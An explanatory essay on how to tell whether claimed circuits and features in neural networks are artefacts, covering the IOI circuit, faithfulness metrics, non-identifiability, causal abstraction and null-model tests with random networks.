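# How to tell whether a claimed circuit or feature in a neural network is an artefact

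## What a circuit or feature claim says, and how it can be false

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network works, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. Most of their findings are claims about circuits or features. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that they claim represents a concept.

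Some of these findings are artefacts, which means that the method, the data or chance produced them and they do not reflect the computation they are supposed to describe. An artefact can have as clean a diagram and as high a score as a real discovery, so it helps to know what the diagrams and scores consist of.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its weights are numbers learned in training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with every prompt.

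Each token position has a residual stream, a list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. By the last layer, the stream is the sum of the token's starting representation and everything the components have added. A final matrix turns that sum into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed, and much circuit research depends on this.

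Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position assigns a weight to each earlier position, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the stream at its own position. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform only what is already in the stream at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because of its size, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in total. A component is a head, an MLP block, or a single neuron inside an MLP block.

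### How researchers find a circuit

Finding a circuit starts with a task narrow enough to score automatically, a set of prompts for it, and a second set in which the crucial information differs. A common score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running the network on "the capital of France is", overwriting one component's activation with its activation from "the capital of Italy is", and measuring how far the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. A large shift means that the component carries something that differs between the prompts. The experiment doesn't test for anything the prompts share,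 such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Setting it to zero can disrupt later components for reasons unrelated to the task, because they may rely on the activation's usual average. Patching or ablating every connection in a large model takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of each patch. EAP and EAP-IG are the versions for connections.

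The researchers score every component this way and keep those with large effects. Finally, they ablate the others and check whether the kept components still do the task. Faithfulness is how closely the kept components match the full model.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied this procedure to GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean difference of 3.56.

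Researchers still use the task as a testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some third word above both. Wang and colleagues reported that the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

The claimed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. In the network, duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and signal that a repetition has occurred and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Previous token heads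 and induction heads detect the repetition by another route, negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over if somebody ablates the main ones. In all, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

Wang and colleagues found them by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen connections and leaves its other effects alone. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name repeats. Patching three heads in the late layers made the logit difference drop sharply. This showed that the heads mattered but not what they did, so the label "name mover" rests on separate checks. The heads attended to "Mary" with an average probability of 0.59. When the researchers simulated a head attending perfectly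 to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The faithfulness measure uses F(C), the average logit difference over IOI prompts when the circuit C runs alone, with every head outside it set to its average activation on the three-name sentences. M is the full model.

faithfulness = 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)

The gap was 0.46, which is 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Other defensible choices of ablation or metric give different percentages.

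The faithfulness formula compares averages over prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a score of 15 and "John" 11, a difference of 4, while the circuit alone gives them 13 and 10, a difference of 3. Faithfulness is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Suppose that on a second prompt the model's difference is again 4 and the circuit's is 5. Both average differences are now 4, so faithfulness rises to 100%, although the circuit was off by a quarter on each prompt.

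Wang and colleagues did not regard the 87% as sufficient, and their comparison with a cruder circuit shows why. That circuit left out the backup and negative heads, yet its gap was only 0.1, or about 97% on the same formula. It therefore scored higher on faithfulness despite omitting backup heads that play a real role in the model. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

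They therefore added a completeness test: remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still behave alike. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. It failed when they searched for the most damaging set, with gaps of up to 3.09. (That also happens to be 87% of the model's logit difference, so the paper contains two 87% figures with nearly opposite meanings.)

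Another task that recurs in the literature is greater-than. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested whether GPT-2 small, given an opening such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", favoured two-digit endings above 32. Their circuit, in which late MLP blocks do most of the computation, recovered 89.5% of the model's score.

### How features come out of a sparse autoencoder

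Looking for concepts in single neurons mostly fails, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on another network's activations. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from the few that are not:

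x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant offset, the d's are directions in a learned dictionary that may have millions of entries, called latents, and each a is the strength of one latent on this input. Training favors accurate reconstruction and few active latents at once. To name a latent, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they share.

A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is supposed to be part of the original network. Calling a latent a feature is at first only a guess that the two match. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in this field have commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. They cite work on BERT, a Google language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

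Probing instead starts from the concept. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but it does not show that the network uses it, which is the reason Hanna and colleagues gave for preferring interventions.

### Artefacts, and findings that are merely incomplete or overstated

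The IOI result combines four claims: the 26 heads are enough for most of the task, they do it in the three steps described, the other heads contribute little, and all this holds for sentences like those in the templates. One of these can be false while the others are true, so a flaw in a circuit claim does not necessarily make the whole claim an artefact.

Incompleteness is the mildest fault. Wang and colleagues report several gaps in their own account, but these do not show that the name movers are fictitious. Besides the failed worst-case test, they did not intervene on the MLP blocks, although knocking out every MLP block after the first leaves the model unable to do the task. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

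A claim is overstated when it is true of only some of the cases it covers. For example, showing how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects on a set of templates does not establish that language models in general do it the same way. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium gave reason for caution about generalizing. That model also had a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

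The IOI circuit would be an artefact if, for example, patching had put the network into an unnatural state and the "name movers" were only the heads most sensitive to the disturbance. The original paper's best evidence on this question comes from an experiment on the intact model, without patching. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% in a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing of any circuit, and the experiment does not show that particular heads play their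 claimed roles. But it does support the duplicate-detection step with evidence that is free of patching's weaknesses.

Researchers can extend an incomplete finding and reword an overstated one. An artefact they have to give up.

### The dead salmon

A well-known demonstration of an artefact comes from brain imaging. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, reported a functional MRI scan of a dead salmon. The task was to look at photographs of people in social situations and judge what they were feeling. Functional MRI tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the analysis tests each voxel for a difference between task and rest.

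Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Applied to 8,064 independent tests, that threshold lets through about eight false positives on average. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, partly because the standard processing blurs them together, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel survived, even at very lenient settings.

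In a later journal article of nearly the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers with the relevant kind of analysis in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had skipped the correction (193 of 260 had made it). The study won an Ig Nobel Prize. The same scan gave the correct answer once the researchers analysed it properly, so Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* was right to reject some people's conclusion that the study proved brain scanning worthless.

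### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the term "dead salmon" to neural networks, for cases where someone runs a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. These cases belong to the wider class of interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look valid but don't reflect the computation. The position paper draws heavily on other people's experiments, but it separates four failures that are usually grouped together as "fragility".

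The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified stand-in for the network, and judges it by how well it answers questions about the network:

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures error, and e comes from some class of admissible explanations. In the IOI case, the admissible explanations are sets of heads, the quantity to explain is the model's logit difference, and D is the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. The failure modes are four different ways L can go wrong.

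Estimation error occurs when an analysis picks a poor explanation because of limited data or chance. Examples include results that vary with the random seed or the sample, and failure to correct for multiple tests. In the paper's example, which closely follows the salmon one, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. They then correlated many components of its activations, layer by layer, with whether the sentence was favourable. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05 before correction. The researchers do not expect these to survive correction, but a probe on the same random network also scored above chance, which is harder to dismiss.

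Under misspecification, even the best admissible explanation fits badly, so L stays high. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be an example. Sharkey and colleagues note that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, its language modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The latents therefore missed a good deal of what the model used. This result is evidence of misspecification but not proof, because it shows only that one trained SAE fitted badly, and a better-trained one might fit better.

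Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations reach the same lowest L. Suppose a network contains two parallel pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit containing either pathway alone is then perfectly faithful. The crude IOI circuit and the 26-head one come close to this in a real model, since faithfulness gives no reason to prefer the fuller one. An explanation is identifiable if the chosen evidence could single it out. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help.

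The last failure is that L can be low, well estimated and unique, yet measure something other than what the researcher claimed. For example, a probe might detect favourable reviews. A word like "terrible" already conveys sentiment, so the activations contain that information before the network has computed anything. The probe measures what a classifier can read from the activations, which does not support the claim that the network works out sentiment.

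*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and null models (systems built to lack the claimed mechanism, for comparison) deal with much of the mismatch. That ranking is an argument about causes and comes with no count of how often each failure occurs. The modes are also hard to tell apart from outside. A circuit that comes out differently on a second run may reflect too little data, or it may reflect two pathways between which the method chose arbitrarily, and only further tests will separate those possibilities. What a reader can observe are symptoms:

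- A different circuit or set of features fits the same evidence equally well.
- The same analysis gives a similar result on a network with random weights, or random directions do as well as the learned ones.
- The finding changes with the random seed.
- It weakens or vanishes when the prompts or the data change.
- The score depends heavily on the type of ablation or on the metric.
- The circuit covers much of the model, or ablating it harms unrelated tasks just as badly.
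- The method misses mechanisms that researchers planted in a test network.
- Replications fail, or the effect is far larger than earlier work would lead one to expect.

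## Why several explanations can fit the same network

Two circuits can fit the same evidence equally well even in a network with only two internal components. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

The network has one input, X, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output, Y, is A OR B, so it always equals X.

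A circuit here is a choice of nodes to keep, and researchers ablate the rest by setting them to 0. If they keep only A, then Y = A OR 0 = X, which is right for both inputs. Keeping only B works for the same reason, and keeping both changes nothing. Keeping neither makes Y always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. If L is the circuit's average error and the only question is what the network outputs, then:

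L({A}) = L({B}) = L({A, B}) = 0, and L(∅) = p

Three circuits are perfectly faithful but differ in which nodes produce the behaviour. More data can't distinguish between them, because there are only two possible inputs and all three circuits give the correct output for both.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, even though it is the only candidate that contains both of the network's pathways, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No criterion that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

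Interventions distinguish these explanations. If researchers force A to 1 in the full network, Y becomes 1 whatever the input. But in circuit {B}, A stays ablated, so forcing it has no effect and the output is still X, which is wrong whenever X is 0.

| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | X | 1 | X |
| Circuit {B} | X | X | 1 |
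| Circuit {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the full network in every column. If the three questions count equally, {A} and {B} each have an error of (1 − p)/3 and {A, B} has none, so the explanation is now identifiable. The appendix also shows that, as long as some admissible explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but cannot create new ones, and dropping questions has the opposite effect.

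The choice of intervention matters a good deal. Forcing A to 0, which is an ordinary ablation, leaves the full network's output at X because B still carries the signal. The same is true of B. Researchers who ablated one node at a time and kept those with large effects would therefore keep neither. (Language models can also compensate for an ablation, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit.)

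Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a motor area of the mouse brain, where activity in both hemispheres predicts the animal's next movement. The activity pattern recovered quickly when experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, but when they silenced both, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. This indicated that either hemisphere could maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

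It is easy to see which interventions will separate the pathways in the two-node network. This is harder in a large network, where redundant pathways may operate only on some inputs, and *The Dead Salmons* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

Underspecification means that the observations constrain the possible explanations too little, so many explanations fit. It mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that observe a network without intervening on it. Suppose a function g turns underlying concepts z into activations v, so v = g(z), and researchers can see only v. If h is any reversible scrambling of the concepts, then a function that unscrambles h(z) and then applies g produces exactly the same activations. So researchers cannot tell from v alone whether the underlying concepts are z or h(z).

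Researchers can reduce the number of competing explanations by restricting which kinds they allow, for example by using a weaker probe or assuming that concepts combine linearly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already impose strong restrictions of this kind, but Hu and colleagues still regard SAE features as underdetermined because an SAE's decomposition of a model's activity is not unique.

Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. Restricting the candidate explanations may not help, as the tie between {A} and {B} showed.

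Despite both problems, patching a given head with a given replacement on given prompts gives a definite number for the effect. The ambiguity arises when researchers infer from this number that the mechanism is located in that head.

### Testing every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this ambiguity in trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit, which is infeasible for a language model. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

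Méloux and colleagues followed two search strategies that together cover most circuit research. One strategy finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. To apply it, they ran every sub-network on its own and kept those with perfect accuracy. For each one, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

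The other strategy begins with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places where its variables might be. The test is an interchange intervention. Researchers patch the activations that supposedly hold a variable, using their values from another input, and make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. (Forcing A to 1 in the two-node network is a swap of this kind, because 1 is the value A takes when X is 1.)

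Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Both reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they had 159 different placements in the same six hidden neurons.

The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count different placements of the same algorithm as incompatible, and some of the algorithms are near-duplicates. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect placements. Two of the four amount to "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are equivalent, and they occupy the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The two algorithms in the main example do differ in substance, because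 they break the problem into different intermediate results, and even a perfect IIA did not distinguish between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components in these runs.

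Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. The ambiguity may therefore be smaller in language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same components. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

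There is little evidence on whether larger networks also have several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But the part they searched had only three neurons per layer before the output, so it was about as small as the toy networks. They acknowledge that transformers trained on varied text may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

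### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues placed variables in sets of neurons. Many researchers do not expect variables to correspond to neurons, so they first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed coordinates, then reverse the transformation. They train the map so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, and they treat a high IIA as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

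The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on its variables has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network. In practice, alignment maps are nearly always linear, but the definition does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

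1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

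The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activations determine the input, then a complicated enough map can calculate any variable of the algorithm from them and put its value in one coordinate. When researchers change that coordinate, the reverse map can turn the result into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map in effect acts as a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve its input and be capable of producing every output.

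The theorem concerns what the definitions allow, and it does not guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data. It also does not apply to a random network that fails the task, because such a network violates the fifth assumption. *The Dead Salmons* overstates the result by calling it a proof about random networks, for which the evidence comes from experiments.

In their first set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a small MLP that decides whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation (equal or unequal). With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms they tested, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant variables. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on MLPs with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. For a third algorithm, which starts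 by copying one of the inputs, IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their non-linear map was too small, so the fit that the theorem shows to be possible was not always easy to achieve in practice.

They then used the IOI task with Pythia, a family of language models released at many sizes and stages of training. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but a non-linear map could also align the algorithm with the smaller models. The IIA was 100% at every model size even when the weights were random. A random network cannot have learned to identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied the missing part of the computation.

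In a further test, the training and test sentences contained different names, and the IIA on the test sentences was low. The map had learned something about particular names, but the algorithm is supposed to work for any name. IIA was still high on new sentences with familiar names, and a researcher could easily have mistaken that for generalization.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, even if it is hard to find. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that this may be true but replies that a realist still needs evidence that identifies that algorithm over the alternatives. In the two-node network, for example, {A, B} is the right answer, but faithfulness alone could not reveal it. Méloux and colleagues add that the usual tests are weaker than the theory behind them, because full causal abstraction requires an account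 of every low-level state and a causal reason for leaving out any component. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under interventions, that agreement may not show where in the network each variable is represented.

Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation that fits, which clearly counts against the non-linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls the maps that Sutter and colleagues need "rather gerrymandered", and it connects their result to an old worry in philosophy that almost any physical system can count as performing almost any computation if the rules for matching them are loose enough. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and they note that an earlier debate about how powerful a probe should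 be ended without a resolution.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, and the Pythia results give this some support. The IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only linear maps therefore reduces the freedom to invent explanations but does not remove it. For circuits, Méloux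 and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account.

Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across conditions and implementations. The components may vary while the algorithm stays the same, in which case the algorithm was the right thing to explain. This would reconcile many of the 159 placements in the XOR network, which differ only in which neurons hold a variable, but not all of them, because two different algorithms fitted that network perfectly.

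Pragmatists argue that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control what the network does. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons* is broadly sympathetic to this view but warns that a test of usefulness can also give false positives if nobody compares the result with a null model.

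How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Circuit {A} is a good guide to what the two-node network will output. But someone who relied on it to remove the behaviour would delete A, and the output would not change. They would need to know that either pathway is sufficient. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends reporting this when the evidence cannot separate the candidates.

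## Comparing the finding with randomised networks and random features

Sutter and colleagues also tested their non-linear maps on Pythia models with random weights, so they could tell that the maps were supplying part of the computation. Researchers can check almost any interpretability method by repeating the analysis on something that lacks the claimed mechanism and seeing whether the result gets worse. The substitute can be a network with random weights, a set of random features, or a task that the network never learned.

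### The original checks on saliency maps

The idea became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for the methods that produce these maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a good deal in both tests.

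Maps made from the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score responds to each pixel, changed when the weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the backward pass, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. With a third method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape comes through whatever the weights are. However, the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the originals. Someone judging the maps by eye would probably have missed the problem.

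*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images used. If a picture contains a single object, a good saliency map and a mere outline can look alike. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. Its earlier failure was partly due to the choice of test images.

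### Turning the comparison into a p-value

One random network gives only a rough comparison, because another might have scored higher or lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a proper statistical test, which works for probes, circuits and most other methods:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the real network.
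2. Decide what to randomise and create B randomised versions of the network. These are the null models.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null model and calculate the same statistic.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real network, and calculate p.

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (B + 1)

When researchers compare a circuit from a trained network with random networks, they have to search each random network for its own best circuit. If they take the shortcut of scoring the same heads in the random networks, the trained network has an unfair advantage, because it is the only one they searched.

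Suppose a probe reads some property from the real network with 85% accuracy, and B = 20. If the best of the 20 random networks reaches 79%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of them reaches 86%, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant. The added 1 in the formula counts the real network as one of the group. If the real network were no different from the random ones, each of the 21 would be equally likely to score highest, so the real one would do so by chance one time in 21.

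Twenty null models are therefore just enough for one test, but not for many. A researcher who tests each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for this, needs a p-value of about 0.004, which takes around 240 random networks. A low p-value also doesn't guarantee a large effect. If 20 random networks all score between 78.9% and 79.1%, a trained network at 79.5% beats all of them by only about half a percentage point.

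### Choosing what to randomise

A null model should resemble the real network as closely as possible, except that it lacks the claimed mechanism. The parts a researcher leaves intact determine how to interpret a good result. One useful choice is to keep the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a better score on the real network indicates |
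|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the result, perhaps only through the embeddings |
| All the layers, but not the embeddings | Architecture, inputs and token vectors | The trained layers add or preserve something that random layers do not |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | The result depends on what that block learned |
| The labels that a probe learns to predict | The trained network and its activations | The probe found a real association and not a chance fit |

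Shuffling a probe's labels is cheap, but it is a weak test of claims about computation. A probe that only picks up on words like "terrible" will still beat shuffled labels easily. (Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the network itself, which is a stronger test but seldom affordable for a language model.)

*The Dead Salmons* also suggests applying a random rotation to a layer's activations, which takes at most one run of the network. This can help test a claim about particular neurons, since the rotation mixes them together. It is no use for testing a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and perform as well as before.

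### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 null models. The first experiment again used BERT and film reviews, this time with 1,000 sentences. At every layer of the trained model, a linear probe predicted whether a review was favourable much better than chance. But the trained model did not score significantly higher than the randomly reinitialised ones at any layer. At a threshold of 0.05, this means that at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks scored at least as high as the trained model. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so an experiment with more sentences might have detected a significant difference there.

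In the second experiment, a probe predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers scored significantly above the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe can learn it from the token's embedding, and enough of the embedding survives a pass through random layers. Comparing against random networks avoids attributing this part of the accuracy to the trained layers.

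The third experiment repeated one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for signs that language models contain a map of the world. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on the place names. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers after them.

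A probe on the embeddings alone, before the network had computed anything, reached an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained layers scored somewhat higher than random ones, and in the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random scores. This multiple is so large partly because the scores varied very little between random networks.

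*The Dead Salmons* concludes that the trained model eventually represents location beyond what its embeddings contain. For this to hold, the trained layers must score above 0.45, not just above the random layers' 0.38. Trained layers that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45 without having learned any geography.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers train a probe to detect a concept they have chosen, so it is perhaps not surprising that a probe can find traces of one in a random network. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept in advance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. One version had new random values for all its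 weights, another kept the trained embeddings, and the third was the original model before training. For the first two, the researchers matched the mean and variance of every trained weight matrix. They also ran a control in which they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, generated anew every time the token appeared.

An SAE has too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers often score them by auto-interpretability. A language model receives texts that activate a latent and explains what they have in common. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in other examples activate the latent. Heap and colleagues did this for 100 latents from each SAE. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

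In the smallest model, random networks had lower auto-interpretability scores than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings.

A random network could score so well because a latent that tracks a token rather than a meaning is easy to explain and score. One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, was active on the word "trainers", whether the text concerned tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some latents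 in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, while latents with a wide spread in the random networks tended to have poor explanations, a difference that an average score over 100 latents doesn't show.

There is a simple reason why random layers leave so much for an SAE to find. Write an activation vector as x = Dz, with the feature directions as the columns of D and their strengths, mostly zero, in z. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

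Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is still the same sparse list. If words and their embeddings already have sparse structure, random matrices will preserve it. Transformers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also tried a small random MLP. Its outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which suggests that random networks may create some of this structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect matters more.

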